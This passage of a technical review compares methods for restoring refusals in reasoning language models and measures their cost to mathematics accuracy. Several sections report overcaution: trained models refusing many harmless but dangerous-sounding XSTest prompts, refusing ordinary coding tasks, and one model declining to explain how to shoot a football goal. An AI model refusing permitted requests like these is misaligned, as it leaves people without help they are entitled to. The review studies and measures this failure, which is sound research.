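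SPARD, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, also alternates between the two kinds of data, but it uses the refusals only when they are needed. After each step on the user's data, it measures the loss $\ell$ on a refusal example. If $\ell$ is below a threshold $\tau$, training continues. Otherwise it moves the weights against the gradient $g$ of that loss, by

$$\alpha g, \qquad \alpha = \min\!\left(\frac{\ell-\tau}{\|g\|^2},\ \eta\right),$$

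where the first quantity is the step that would bring the loss back to the threshold if the loss were linear, and $\eta$ is a cap. This cost about one point of accuracy on each model. Without the cap, the Qwen model's harmful score fell further, from 9.45 to 5.03, but its accuracy fell from 85.77% to 81.92%. The accuracy loss therefore depends on how hard the refusals push on the weights as well as on how many there are.

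### SafeChain with reasoning data added

Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, realigned four finished reasoning models, three DeepSeek distilled models and OpenThinker-7B, by training them on SafeChain mixed with reasoning examples meant to preserve accuracy. They used rank-16 LoRA on every linear layer. They also tested circuit breakers and their own method, SafeReAct. Each cell below gives GSM8K accuracy, MATH500 accuracy and the harmful score on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, all in percent.

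| Model | Before | SafeChain + reasoning data | Circuit breakers | SafeReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled Llama-8B | 88 / 81 / 33 | 63 / 66 / 27 | 85 / 79 / 2 | 87 / 80 / 0 |
| DeepSeek distilled Qwen-7B | 92 / 83 / 45 | 71 / 70 / 8 | 92 / 82 / 47 | 91 / 81 / 1 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 93 / 78 / 43 | 79 / 69 / 9 | 85 / 73 / 41 | 91 / 76 / 0 |
| DeepSeek distilled Qwen-14B | 94 / 85 / 23 | 81 / 75 / 7 | 86 / 82 / 17 | 94 / 84 / 0 |

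Li and colleagues put the accuracy loss from SafeChain at about 20%. In their table, the loss is 13 to 25 points on GSM8K (18 on average) and 9 to 15 points on MATH500 (12 on average). Even the smallest of these losses is more than three standard errors, so chance doesn't explain them.

The experiment included no SafeChain run without reasoning data, so we can't tell whether the added examples protected accuracy, even though the results seem to show that they didn't. Li and colleagues also don't state the mixing ratio, and they call the added data s1K in one place and LIMO in another. Each of those sets has about 1,000 examples, so if they used one of them with all 40,000 SafeChain examples, the model saw about 40 safety examples for every reasoning example.

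A short calculation shows why the ratio matters. Suppose a share $w$ of each batch is safety data with gradient $g_s$, and the rest is reasoning data with gradient $g_r$. Under the first-order approximation that Sun and colleagues used, one training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the reasoning loss by about

$$-\eta\left[(1-w)\,\|g_r\|^2 + w\,\langle g_s, g_r\rangle\right].$$

The first term always improves reasoning. The step does damage only if the gradients oppose each other strongly enough that

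$$-\langle g_s, g_r\rangle > \frac{1-w}{w}\,\|g_r\|^2 .$$

The factor $(1-w)/w$ is the number of reasoning examples per safety example. It is about 33 when a developer adds 3% refusals, and would be 1/40 in the SafeChain mixture just described. In a finished reasoning model, $g_r$ starts out small because the model already solves such problems well, so safety data can do some damage under either mixture. As the reasoning loss rises, $g_r$ usually grows and counteracts the damage, but only very weakly at a ratio of 1/40.

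Other groups' results also suggest that something besides the missing reasoning data caused these losses. The distilled Qwen-7B model lost 13 points on MATH500 in Li and colleagues' run, but about one point in *Beyond SFT* and none in the run by Jiang and colleagues. Neither of those runs added reasoning data. Li and colleagues may have trained the model harder. Their run cut its harmful score from 45 to 8, whereas the SafeChain run in *Beyond SFT* left safety unchanged. They don't give the learning rate for SafeChain, but they estimate that the training took more than ten times the resources of SafeReAct. Their accuracy tests may also have inflated the measured loss by cutting off or misreading answers. They measured 83% on MATH500 before safety training, while *Beyond SFT* measured 92% for the same model with a limit of 32,000 tokens.

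### SafeReAct and circuit breakers

SafeReAct came out of an experiment in which Li and colleagues tried three ways of making a reasoning model safer through its prompt, without changing its weights. These included showing it examples of refusals and reminding it to behave responsibly. All three lowered the harmful score, but they also lowered GSM8K accuracy, from 88% to between 75% and 81% for the distilled Llama-8B model and from 92% to between 81% and 87% for the distilled Qwen-7B model. A prompt can't erase an ability, so a model can score lower simply because it has become more cautious. Part of the accuracy loss after safety training may have the same cause.

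They hypothesize that reasoning training masks a model's refusals without removing them. To test this, they scored each weight by its size multiplied by the strength of its inputs. They then deleted the 40% of weights that scored highest on reasoning problems, except those also in the top 30% on safety data. This made the models clearly safer, whereas deleting 20% of the weights at random did not.

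SafeReAct uses this pruned copy as a target. Training adjusts LoRA adapters so that the model's internal activations on harmful prompts move towards those of the pruned copy. A second loss keeps its activations on LIMO's reasoning examples close to those of the original model. At step $t$ of $T$, the total loss is

$$\alpha\left(1-\frac{t}{2T}\right)\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}},$$

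so training begins with safety alone and ends with equal weight on both. The whole run takes 300 steps with 16 examples each. This is also a form of data mixing, but the model doesn't have to imitate either the refusals or the solutions in a data set. On reasoning problems, its target is its own earlier behavior.

SafeReAct lowered accuracy by at most two points on either benchmark and brought the harmful score to 0 or 1. The accuracy result partly reflects a favorable choice of $\alpha$. Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10 for the main runs, which gave the best GSM8K score of the four values they tried. With the other three values, the distilled Qwen-7B model lost between four and six points on GSM8K instead of one. They recommend choosing $\alpha$ on a separate evaluation set for each new model, and a developer who does so might see a somewhat larger loss than the table shows. Their use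 of JailbreakBench to choose how many weights to prune also weakens the safety result.

Circuit breakers, a defense for chat models, use a similar method with the opposite aim. They push the activations on harmful prompts away from their original values, so that the model can't continue with a coherent harmful answer. OpenThinker-7B lost eight points on GSM8K and five on MATH500, and the 14-billion-parameter model lost eight and three. Li and colleagues describe this as a drop of nearly 10%. OpenThinker-7B did not become measurably safer, with a harmful score of 41 instead of 43. Only the distilled Llama-8B model became much safer, and it lost three points on GSM8K and two on MATH500.

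Li and colleagues suggest that circuit breakers failed on the Qwen-based models because their responses differ greatly from those in the circuit-breaker training data. A lack of reasoning data could be another reason for the accuracy loss. SafeReAct used LIMO to preserve the model's reasoning, but Li and colleagues mention no such data for the circuit-breaker runs. If those runs had none, testing circuit breakers with LIMO would show how much of the difference comes from the reasoning data.

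### Mixing prompts in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning the model writes its own responses, so the developer mixes prompts and decides how to reward each kind. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, found that training on harmful prompts alone works poorly. Their method, TARS, takes a chat model with 1.5 billion parameters and first trains it to write a chain of thought, using about 3,600 responses by DeepSeek-R1 to harmful prompts. It then trains the model with GRPO on 2,000 new prompts.

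In Kim and colleagues' early runs, every prompt was harmful and the reward depended only on whether the answer was safe, so irrelevant and blank answers earned the full reward, as refusals did. The reward soon reached its maximum and response length collapsed. One of these models, asked how to shoot a goal in football, reasoned that instructions might be risky and declined to give any. When the earlier training data included some empty chains of thought, reinforcement learning made the model stop reasoning altogether. This may help explain the large losses from DirectRefusal's fixed thought. However, DirectRefusal uses supervised training, and Kim and colleagues didn't measure the mathematics accuracy of their collapsed models.

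The collapse was fixed by adding equal numbers of ordinary requests and harmless requests that sound harmful. A separate reward model scores the answers to these for helpfulness, so models no longer gain reward by refusing them. Across mixes with 10% to 90% harmful prompts, the models reasoned at greater length when more of the prompts were harmless.

The version with half harmful prompts scored higher than the original chat model on GPQA and MATH500, and slightly lower on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. None of the harmless prompts came from a mathematics or code data set, which suggests that general requests can be enough to prevent damage. But the result doesn't measure the safety tax, because the starting model had no reasoning training to lose. Kim and colleagues note that the model's accuracy is well below that of models trained for mathematics.

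*Beyond SFT* measures this in finished reasoning models. The table compares its reinforcement learning run on STAR-1's requests with supervised training on several safety data sets. It leaves out SafeChain, whose small losses were covered earlier. R2D-R1 is another safety data set with long chains of thought, and CPO trains on pairs of safe and unsafe reasoning from R2D-R1. Accuracies are in percent, and higher AttaQ scores are safer.

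| Model and training | GPQA | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AttaQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled Qwen-7B | 49.24 | 92.00 | 46.30 | 30.52 | 0.37 |
| + R2D-R1, supervised | 46.53 | 86.80 | 39.64 | 29.38 | 0.56 |
| + CPO | 47.85 | 90.75 | 41.67 | 27.86 | 0.59 |
| + STAR-1, supervised | 47.54 | 91.80 | 46.88 | 31.87 | 0.76 |
| + reinforcement learning | 49.68 | 92.30 | 49.53 | 32.14 | 0.78 |
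| Qwen3-8B | 59.53 | 96.40 | 74.22 | 40.57 | 0.73 |
| + R2D-R1, supervised | 51.83 | 91.70 | 60.05 | 36.04 | 0.75 |
| + CPO | 53.54 | 95.55 | 68.33 | 42.29 | 0.79 |
| + STAR-1, supervised | 59.79 | 95.50 | 74.69 | 42.55 | 0.78 |
| + reinforcement learning | 58.33 | 96.40 | 75.16 | 44.11 | 0.81 |

R2D-R1 lowered the average of the four accuracies the most, by 3.9 points on the first model and 7.8 on the second. The gains from reinforcement learning are too small to be real improvements, since 3.23 points on AIME 2024 is about one problem.

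*Beyond SFT* describes no reasoning data in any of these runs, so the small losses from STAR-1 and reinforcement learning apparently did not depend on mixing. The reward is a likely reason that reinforcement learning on harmful prompts alone didn't cause the collapse that Kim and colleagues saw. *Beyond SFT* used a general reward model trained on human preferences, which can score a thoughtful refusal higher than an empty one. When Kim and colleagues applied such a model to harmful prompts, they got nearly the same balance between safety and over-refusal as they did from mixing.

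*Beyond SFT* also examines how safety training affects a model's uncertainty. It forces each version of the distilled Qwen-7B model to follow the same chains of thought, then measures entropy, or how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, at words such as "wait" and "but". On AIME problems, entropy was 3.12 before safety training, 3.00 after reinforcement learning and 2.73 after supervised training on STAR-1. The paper argues that supervised training makes the model explore fewer solutions and so weakens its reasoning. Its accuracy figures don't support the claim of weaker reasoning, at least on AIME 2024, where the supervised model scored 46.88%, compared with 46.30% before safety training.

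### SafeInstr and Lisa on long chains of thought

None of these four papers tests SafeInstr or Lisa during fine-tuning on long chains of thought. The nearest case is Chen and colleagues' Lisa run on Qwen3-8B, a model that can reason at length, but they trained it on GSM8K and don't describe the solutions as long chains of thought. We therefore can't infer from the 2.95-point loss how much Lisa would reduce accuracy while a chat model is learning to reason. Yong and Bach mixed safety examples into the s1.1 reasoning data, which is similar to SafeInstr, but they didn't test the original recipe.

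SafeInstr might affect both safety and accuracy less in this setting, because its refusals are short. Suppose a developer adds 30 refusals of 100 tokens each to 1,000 solutions of 5,000 tokens each. The refusals are 3% of the examples but only 0.06% of the tokens. Many training programs average the loss over tokens, which would give the refusals very little influence. Adding a long chain of thought to each refusal would restore most of that influence, along with some of the risk to accuracy.

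Lisa could substantially lower accuracy for the opposite reason. In the GSM8K runs, it removed 92% of the Qwen2.5-7B model's gain from training and 73% of the Llama model's. Reasoning training on s1.1 raised average accuracy by 22.64 points, so losing the same shares would remove between 16 and 21 points. This is only an extrapolation from two chat models, and a smaller $\rho$ would reduce the loss. The proximal term could be an advantage in realignment, because it would hold the weights near those of a model that can already reason.

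## Safety data written by another model or by the model itself

Reinforcement learning may preserve accuracy because the model learns from its own responses. Xie and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the safety tax in supervised fine-tuning. Their distribution-gap hypothesis is that safety examples lower reasoning accuracy because they differ from what the model would write itself.

The way supervised fine-tuning works makes this plausible. At each position in a training example, the model computes a score for every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities $p$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the scores is

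$$p - e_y,$$

where $e_y$ is 1 for the token that actually comes next and 0 for all others. If the model already gave that token a probability of 0.99, the gradient is close to zero and the weights barely move. If it gave the token 0.01, the gradient is large. Unfamiliar text therefore tends to push harder on the weights, including those that the model uses for mathematics. Some surprise is necessary, though, because a model that learns nothing new from the safety data won't refuse more often.

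### Rewriting the examples with DGR

Xie and colleagues tested the hypothesis by rewording existing safety datasets without changing their content. In their method, distribution-grounded refinement (DGR), the model to be trained is first prompted to rewrite the thought from each safety example in its own words, and then prompted to do the same with the final answer. Two filters check each rewrite. One rejects text that reaches 5,000 tokens without finishing, and the other rejects text with phrases such as "rephrase" or "in other words", which suggest that the model is commenting on the task instead of doing it. If either filter rejects a rewrite, the original text stays. The model then trains on the resulting data in the usual way.

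In DGR, the model paraphrases a refusal it didn't write, without seeing the harmful request. The result may differ from how the model would refuse if it answered the request directly.

The main experiment trained s1.1-7B with the same learning rate and number of epochs as Huang and colleagues. Its safety datasets included DirectRefusal, STAR-1 and R1-ACT, which has 859 harmful and 100 harmless requests. In R1-ACT's harmful examples, the thought consists of a restatement of the request, a judgment that it is harmful and a fixed closing sentence, and the answer is blank. "Safe" is the average percentage of safe responses on three sets of harmful requests.

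| Training data | GPQA | MATH500 | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | Average | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.9 | 81.4 | 81.0 | 28.7 | 57.8 | 38.3 |
| DirectRefusal | 25.8 | 10.2 | 26.6 | 11.5 | 18.5 | 99.5 |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 37.9 | 65.6 | 71.1 | 20.1 | 48.7 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 31.3 | 54.3 | 66.3 | 11.0 | 40.7 | 98.4 |
| STAR-1, rewritten | 34.8 | 64.4 | 69.7 | 7.6 | 44.1 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 24.7 | 20.0 | 35.2 | 4.3 | 21.1 | 98.4 |
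| R1-ACT, rewritten | 31.3 | 59.0 | 60.0 | 18.9 | 42.3 | 98.4 |

Rewriting the safety data removed 77% of the accuracy loss for DirectRefusal, 58% for R1-ACT and 20% for STAR-1, with little reduction in safety. The remaining loss was 9 to 16 points. On s1.1-32B, rewriting DirectRefusal reduced the loss from 21.4 to 8.3 points, averaged over a slightly different set of benchmarks.

The gains on DirectRefusal and R1-ACT are far too large to be noise, but the 3.4-point gain on STAR-1 is doubtful. When Xie and colleagues replaced "This is" with "Below is" in the prompt for rewriting DirectRefusal's answers, average accuracy changed by 2.2 points and MATH500 accuracy by 7.4. The rewritten STAR-1 data also lowered the MMLU-Pro score.

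### How much of the measured loss is lost reasoning

The MMLU-Pro results add to the doubts about this evaluation's absolute scores. The untreated s1.1-7B scored 28.7%, half the Qwen chat model's 57.4% in the same evaluation. Two of the safety-trained models scored 4.3% and 7.6%, although guessing would give a little over 10% because most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options. Scores that far below chance over 12,032 questions suggest that many responses contained no answer the grader could recognize.

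The 5,000-token limit and the answer format may again contribute to the losses, but they don't explain the whole pattern. Even without MMLU-Pro, rewriting reduces the average loss from 46.6 to 9.2 points for DirectRefusal, from 40.8 to 17.3 for R1-ACT and from 16.8 to 11.1 for STAR-1. The token limit is also unlikely to explain the DirectRefusal loss, since training on one-sentence thoughts should shorten responses.

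Refusals may explain part of the drop in accuracy from 81.4% to 10.2%. Xie and colleagues found that the trained models' MATH500 responses shared little wording with those of the original s1.1-7B. They attribute this to the models repeating stock phrases from the safety data, such as "I should not answer this question", but they didn't count how often the models refused to answer.

It is also unclear which effect of rewriting helped. In a published example, the rewritten DirectRefusal thought is "For safety, I must not answer this question", which is hardly closer to a long chain of thought. But if the model's wording varies from one rewrite to the next, the 1,000 examples no longer share one sentence that it can learn to produce after any prompt. That variety could account for much of the gain even if the distribution gap didn't matter. In the published STAR-1 example, a long, hesitant thought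 becomes a short summary with labels for the decision and the response plan, so both length and style change. To separate these effects, one could compare the model's rewrites with equally varied rewrites of the same length by a different model.

### Varying the amount of original and rewritten data

Xie and colleagues ran two further experiments that varied the DirectRefusal data and measured accuracy on MATH500. When they trained s1.1-7B on 100, 300 and 600 original examples, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4% as the number grew. When they kept the total at 600 and raised the share of rewritten examples from 0% to 100%, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%.

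Both experiments appear to include training on 600 original examples, but the result was 16.4% in one and 29.0% in the other. The difference is nearly five standard errors, so separate training runs can vary by more than ten points. The effect of rewriting is about three times as large, so it is probably real.

Xie and colleagues also tracked how similar the trained model's MATH500 responses were to the original model's, using measures of shared wording and meaning. Similarity fell as they added original examples, and most of the measures rose as they added rewritten ones. They take this as evidence that the distribution gap drives the loss of accuracy. But they measured similarity on the same responses that they graded for accuracy. A model that stops solving problems will write different responses whatever the reason, so similarity would correlate with accuracy even if the distribution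 gap were not the cause. A better test would measure how unfamiliar the safety data are to the model before training.

### Ten examples

Restoring refusals takes little data. Training s1.1-7B on ten examples raised its rate of safe responses to harmful requests from 38.3% to 89.3% with DirectRefusal, 98.2% with STAR-1 and 88.4% with R1-ACT. Xie and colleagues conclude that the model already has the knowledge to identify harmful requests and that safety training mainly activates it. This fits Yong and Bach's finding that reasoning models can label harmful prompts correctly while still complying with them.

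These models also refused many harmless requests. The XSTest prompts include harmless questions worded to sound dangerous. The original s1.1-7B answered all of these questions. The table gives the percentage that each trained model refused.

| Dataset | After 10 examples | After the full dataset |
|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 48.2 | 50.2 |
| STAR-1 | 69.8 | 50.8 |
| R1-ACT | 56.2 | 18.8 |

The ten R1-ACT examples were all harmful requests, while the full set includes 100 harmless ones, which probably explains why the full set caused much less over-refusal. There are no accuracy results for the ten-example models, so we can't tell whether so little training avoids the safety tax. Training on only 100 DirectRefusal examples lowered MATH500 accuracy by 25 points.

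### Generating safety data from the model itself

DGR still starts from refusals written by another author, but *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) has the model write the examples from scratch. It uses the 40,000 requests in SafeChain and discards the responses. It places this instruction before each harmful request: "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." The model then writes a chain of thought and a refusal. It answers the harmless requests without the instruction. Llama-Guard removes responses that it classifies as unsafe, and the model trains on the rest with the instruction deleted, so that it learns to refuse without being told to.

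The instruction is needed because a model that usually complies produces few refusals to learn from. Lee and colleagues also tried leaving it out, sampling five responses to each request and keeping the request only if all five were safe. A request to which the model responds safely with probability $\alpha$ is kept with probability $\alpha^5$, which is about 3% when $\alpha$ is one half. The data then consist mostly of requests that the model already handles well, and training on them made Qwen3-8B no safer.

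They support the method with a short derivation. Let $p$ be the model's distribution over responses to a request, and $p^+$ the same distribution restricted to safe responses. Since $p = \alpha p^+$ on safe responses, any distribution $r$ of safe training responses satisfies

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r \,\|\, p) = -\log \alpha + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r \,\|\, p^+).$$

The first term is unavoidable if the model is to be made safe. The second is zero only if the training responses follow the model's own distribution of safe responses, so text from another author increases it. The instruction to refuse also increases it somewhat, because it changes which safe responses the model tends to write. The derivation covers responses to the training requests, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't predict accuracy on mathematics problems.

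### Accuracy by method and model size

Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe with DirectRefusal, SafeChain, STAR-1 and SafePath. SafePath uses 400 examples to train the model to begin its reasoning with "Let's think about safety first" and leaves the rest of the response untrained. Every run used rank-32 LoRA, which may itself limit the loss of accuracy. The accuracy tests allowed 32,768 tokens. The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024, GSM8K, MATH500 and GPQA before safety training, followed by the change in points after each method.

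| Model | Before | DirectRefusal | SafeChain | STAR-1 | SafePath | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.95 | −4.33 | −5.09 | −3.26 | −0.69 | −0.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.87 | −0.89 | −3.94 | +0.15 | −0.27 | −0.48 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.47 | −0.18 | −0.54 | +0.15 | +1.38 | +2.71 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.08 | +1.90 | +2.60 | +2.51 | +2.56 | +2.34 |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.56 | −0.79 | −3.50 | – | – | −0.44 |
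| Qwen3-32B | 82.69 | −0.32 | −2.87 | – | – | +0.16 |
| DeepSeek distilled 1.5B | 53.77 | −0.90 | −0.23 | −1.57 | +0.89 | +3.53 |
| DeepSeek distilled 7B | 69.18 | −1.54 | +0.12 | −0.99 | +0.46 | +0.43 |
| DeepSeek distilled 8B | 67.68 | −4.74 | −3.61 | −3.17 | −1.27 | −0.11 |

All these losses are small compared with the 39.3 points that s1.1-7B lost after DirectRefusal. The two studies differ in models, token limits and training method, so we can't say which difference matters most. The DirectRefusal data may also differ, because Lee and colleagues list WildJailbreak as the source, while Huang and colleagues used questions from BeaverTails. When Lee and colleagues replaced Llama-Guard with another classifier, ThinkSafe's averages changed by up to 1.3 points, so differences of about that size mean little.

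The gains on Qwen3-8B are probably an artifact of a low starting score. Before safety training, the model scored 50.69% on GPQA, less than the 4-billion-parameter model, and every trained version scored at least 57.83%. *Beyond SFT* measured 59.53% for the same model before training. From that starting point, all five changes would be smaller than half a point.

Larger models don't consistently lose less accuracy. Training on SafeChain lowered accuracy by 5.1 points in the smallest Qwen3 model, by almost nothing in the 4-billion-parameter one, and by about three points in each of the two largest. Among the DeepSeek models, the largest lost the most. That model is based on Llama and the other two on Qwen, so the base model may matter more than the number of parameters.

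Accuracy also fell on hard problems, which the averages don't show. SafeChain lowered AIME scores by 4.2 to 10 points in all six Qwen3 models, while GSM8K scores rose in four of them. AIME scores are noisy, but a drop in all six models is unlikely to be chance.

The next table shows what the models gained in safety. Each figure is the average of four percentages: the rate of harmful responses to each of three sets of harmful requests, and the rate of refusals on XSTest's harmless prompts. Lower is better.

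| Model | Before | DirectRefusal | SafeChain | STAR-1 | SafePath | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.2 | 43.9 | 45.3 | 41.9 | 46.2 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.3 | 35.4 | 37.6 | 25.6 | 35.3 | 17.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.6 | 26.1 | 31.6 | 20.4 | 22.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.6 | 23.0 | 29.4 | 15.4 | 20.7 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.4 | 20.2 | 33.1 | – | – | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.7 | 19.8 | 31.7 | – | – | 5.6 |
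| DeepSeek distilled 1.5B | 50.2 | 51.9 | 45.8 | 47.7 | 50.0 | 42.2 |
| DeepSeek distilled 7B | 43.7 | 44.9 | 38.0 | 38.0 | 43.2 | 29.5 |
| DeepSeek distilled 8B | 39.1 | 28.9 | 33.7 | 13.6 | 37.4 | 19.1 |

ThinkSafe did best on every model except the last. DirectRefusal reduced harmful responses in most models but also made them refuse 8% to 84% of the harmless prompts. SafeChain made most of the Qwen3 models less safe, and Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful responses on StrongReject rose from 4.5% to 39.0%. Safety data can therefore act as harmful fine-tuning when the model's own refusals are better than those in the data.

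SafePath barely lowered accuracy, but it also had little effect on safety, partly because its dataset is small. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with SafePath on the same requests as ThinkSafe, the model's safety figure improved from 20.7 to 11.5 and its accuracy stayed about the same. The model being trained doesn't write SafePath's opening phrase itself, but learning the phrase barely affects accuracy, presumably because it is only a few words long.

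### Does it matter who writes the data?

Comparing SafeChain with ThinkSafe tests the distribution-gap hypothesis fairly cleanly, because both methods use the same requests and train for three epochs. ThinkSafe models were more accurate in eight of the nine cases, and by 2.7 points on average across all nine. Lee and colleagues say the advantage of self-written data grows with model size, but for the Qwen3 models it was 4.1 points at the smallest size and 3.0 at the largest.

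Swapping the data between models had a much larger effect. Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B and the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model each write safety data using the ThinkSafe method, then trained each on the other's data. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of average accuracy. It may have learned the weaker model's reasoning habits from the full answers to harmless requests in the data, but it ended about 11 points below that model's own score. In a second swap, between Qwen3-8B and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, both models again lost accuracy, even though the DeepSeek model was learning from a stronger one.

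These results support the hypothesis, but the size of the losses is hard to explain. A DeepSeek model also wrote SafeChain's responses to the same requests, yet training on them lowered Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy by only 3.9 points. If unfamiliar text fully explained the losses, the two should be closer.

Lee and colleagues also used perplexity to measure how unfamiliar the data were before training. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it is 1 for text that a model predicts perfectly and higher for surprising text. For Qwen3-1.7B, it was 1.55 for ThinkSafe data and 7.35 for STAR-1, but neither dataset measurably changed that model's accuracy. STAR-1 is much smaller, at about 625 updates compared with roughly 15,000 for ThinkSafe, so unfamiliar text may be harmless in small amounts but not in large ones.

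Even when the model writes all of its own safety data, the form of that data can greatly reduce accuracy. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues removed the thoughts from ThinkSafe's refusals but kept them in the answers to harmless requests. Average accuracy fell from 77.2% to 57.8% on Qwen3-4B, and from 67.6% to 64.1% on the DeepSeek 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers suggest that switching between thinking and not thinking disrupts the model's chains of thought, though the experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

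Reinforcement learning also uses self-written data, but the model keeps writing new responses as it trains. On Qwen3-0.6B, GRPO averaged 45.7% accuracy, compared with 44.0% for ThinkSafe, but it took 21.3 hours instead of about three and left the model less safe. Adding a penalty to ThinkSafe for drifting from the original model's predictions on harmless requests raised its accuracy to 45.5%.

### Over-refusal as a second cost

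A model that keeps its accuracy in mathematics can still become less useful if it refuses harmless requests. Lee and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B refused only 1.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts after ThinkSafe training. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) retrained four models with these methods and tested them on harder prompts. Their test set had 2,500 harmful requests, most of them jailbreaks, and 2,885 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The table below covers three of the models. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful requests answered, then the percentage of harmless requests refused.

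| Training | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-Reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 / 6.0 | 47.3 / 38.5 | 26.5 / 44.9 |
| STAR-1 | 41.0 / 45.5 | 35.8 / 45.3 | 71.7 / 14.8 |
| R1-ACT | 57.0 / 37.8 | 53.5 / 39.2 | 54.6 / 46.7 |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9 / 44.6 | 40.8 / 40.8 | 18.8 / 52.3 |

Ri and colleagues conclude that such training generally trades one kind of error for the other. On GPT-OSS-20B, for example, ThinkSafe reduced harmful answers by 7.7 points but increased refusals of harmless requests by 7.4. STAR-1 had the opposite effect on the same model and made it much less safe. On Qwen3-8B, however, ThinkSafe reduced harmful answers by 56.0 points and increased wrong refusals by 38.6, so that model became somewhat better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

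The ThinkSafe results may not reflect how the original method performs. Ri and colleagues trained for one epoch instead of three, limited examples to 4,096 tokens and used a different safety classifier. The harder prompts probably also affected the results, since the untrained Qwen3-8B refused 6.0% of them but only 1.1% of the prompts in XSTest.

Over-refusal and the safety tax need separate tests because a model can refuse most harmless prompts that sound dangerous and still attempt mathematics problems. After training on DirectRefusal, Qwen3-0.6B refused 83.6% of the harmless XSTest prompts, but its average reasoning accuracy fell by only 4.3 points.

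Ri and colleagues also found that whether a model refuses or complies is largely determined before it starts to think. A simple classifier using the model's activations at the first token of its thought predicts the outcome with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. This may be why ten examples are enough to change a model's refusals. The thoughts in safety data are still useful, since removing them from ThinkSafe's refusals made the 7- and 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek models less safe and less accurate.

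## Low-rank updates instead of full fine-tuning

A developer can keep the same safety data and limit how much training changes the weights. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) tested this in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* by using LoRA to train on DirectRefusal, the dataset that had lowered s1.1-32B's accuracy by nearly 31 points. They report that LoRA made reasoning models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and left their accuracy close to its starting level.

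### DirectRefusal with rank-1 LoRA

They realigned three DeepSeek distilled models (the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen versions and the 8-billion-parameter Llama version). Full fine-tuning ran for five epochs and LoRA for ten, both at Huang and colleagues' learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$. The LoRA updates had rank 1 and applied only to the MLP layers, which process each token separately. The attention layers, which move information between tokens, stayed frozen. On a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, rank-1 LoRA trains 8,192 numbers, or 0.05% as many as full fine-tuning.

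The safety tests used StrongReject and BeaverTails, with Llama-Guard as the judge. The accuracy tests were AIME 2024, GPQA, HumanEval and MBPP, plus HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which have stricter unit tests. The models answered each question eight times. Each response could be up to 32,768 tokens long, so the token limit probably had little effect on the scores.

Full fine-tuning made all three models safer but less accurate. LoRA largely avoided the loss of accuracy. Xue and Mirzasoleiman mention slight drops with LoRA for the 14-billion-parameter model on AIME and both coding benchmarks, and for the 8-billion-parameter model on AIME. They say the 7-billion-parameter model improved across the benchmarks, although they listed a small loss on GPQA in an earlier version of their paper.

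These results appear in scatter plots without a table of values, so we can't calculate an exact safety tax. A slight drop on AIME may also be noise, because each score is based on 240 answers (eight for each of 30 problems), and random sampling of those answers alone gives a standard error of up to 3.2 points.

The plots show every epoch, but the paper compares LoRA settings by their best checkpoints, meaning those that no other checkpoint from the same run beats on both accuracy and safety. This favors lucky checkpoints, and the LoRA runs had ten chances to produce one while full fine-tuning had five. The extra chances are unlikely to explain a large gap between the two methods, but they could hide a loss of a few points. A developer would also have to choose a checkpoint without seeing the test results.

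### Refusals on coding questions

The coding tests help explain why DirectRefusal lowers accuracy so much. The standard evaluation program starts each response for the model with a sentence announcing a Python script. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed that sentence because it lowered reasoning models' scores by making them skip their chain of thought, and because it forced the fully fine-tuned models to write code when they would otherwise often have refused.

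So at least part of the accuracy loss from full fine-tuning comes from the model refusing harmless coding tasks. The same may have happened in Huang and colleagues' experiment. If so, LoRA might preserve accuracy mainly by limiting refusals to harmful requests. Counting refusals on each benchmark would show how much of the loss they cause.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspect that the added sentence also explains the suspiciously low starting scores on HumanEval in the SafeChain paper.

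Their tests included no harmless requests that sound dangerous, so they don't show whether rank-1 LoRA avoids the over-refusal that Lee and colleagues found after training on DirectRefusal with LoRA.

### Is the learning rate to blame?

Using one learning rate for both methods may make the comparison unfair, because LoRA usually needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning. In the earlier STAR-1 experiments, full fine-tuning used rates five to ten times lower, and reasoning models lost at most three points of accuracy. Xue and Mirzasoleiman didn't try DirectRefusal at a lower rate, so we can't tell how much of LoRA's advantage comes from its low rank and how much from a learning rate that was too high for full fine-tuning.

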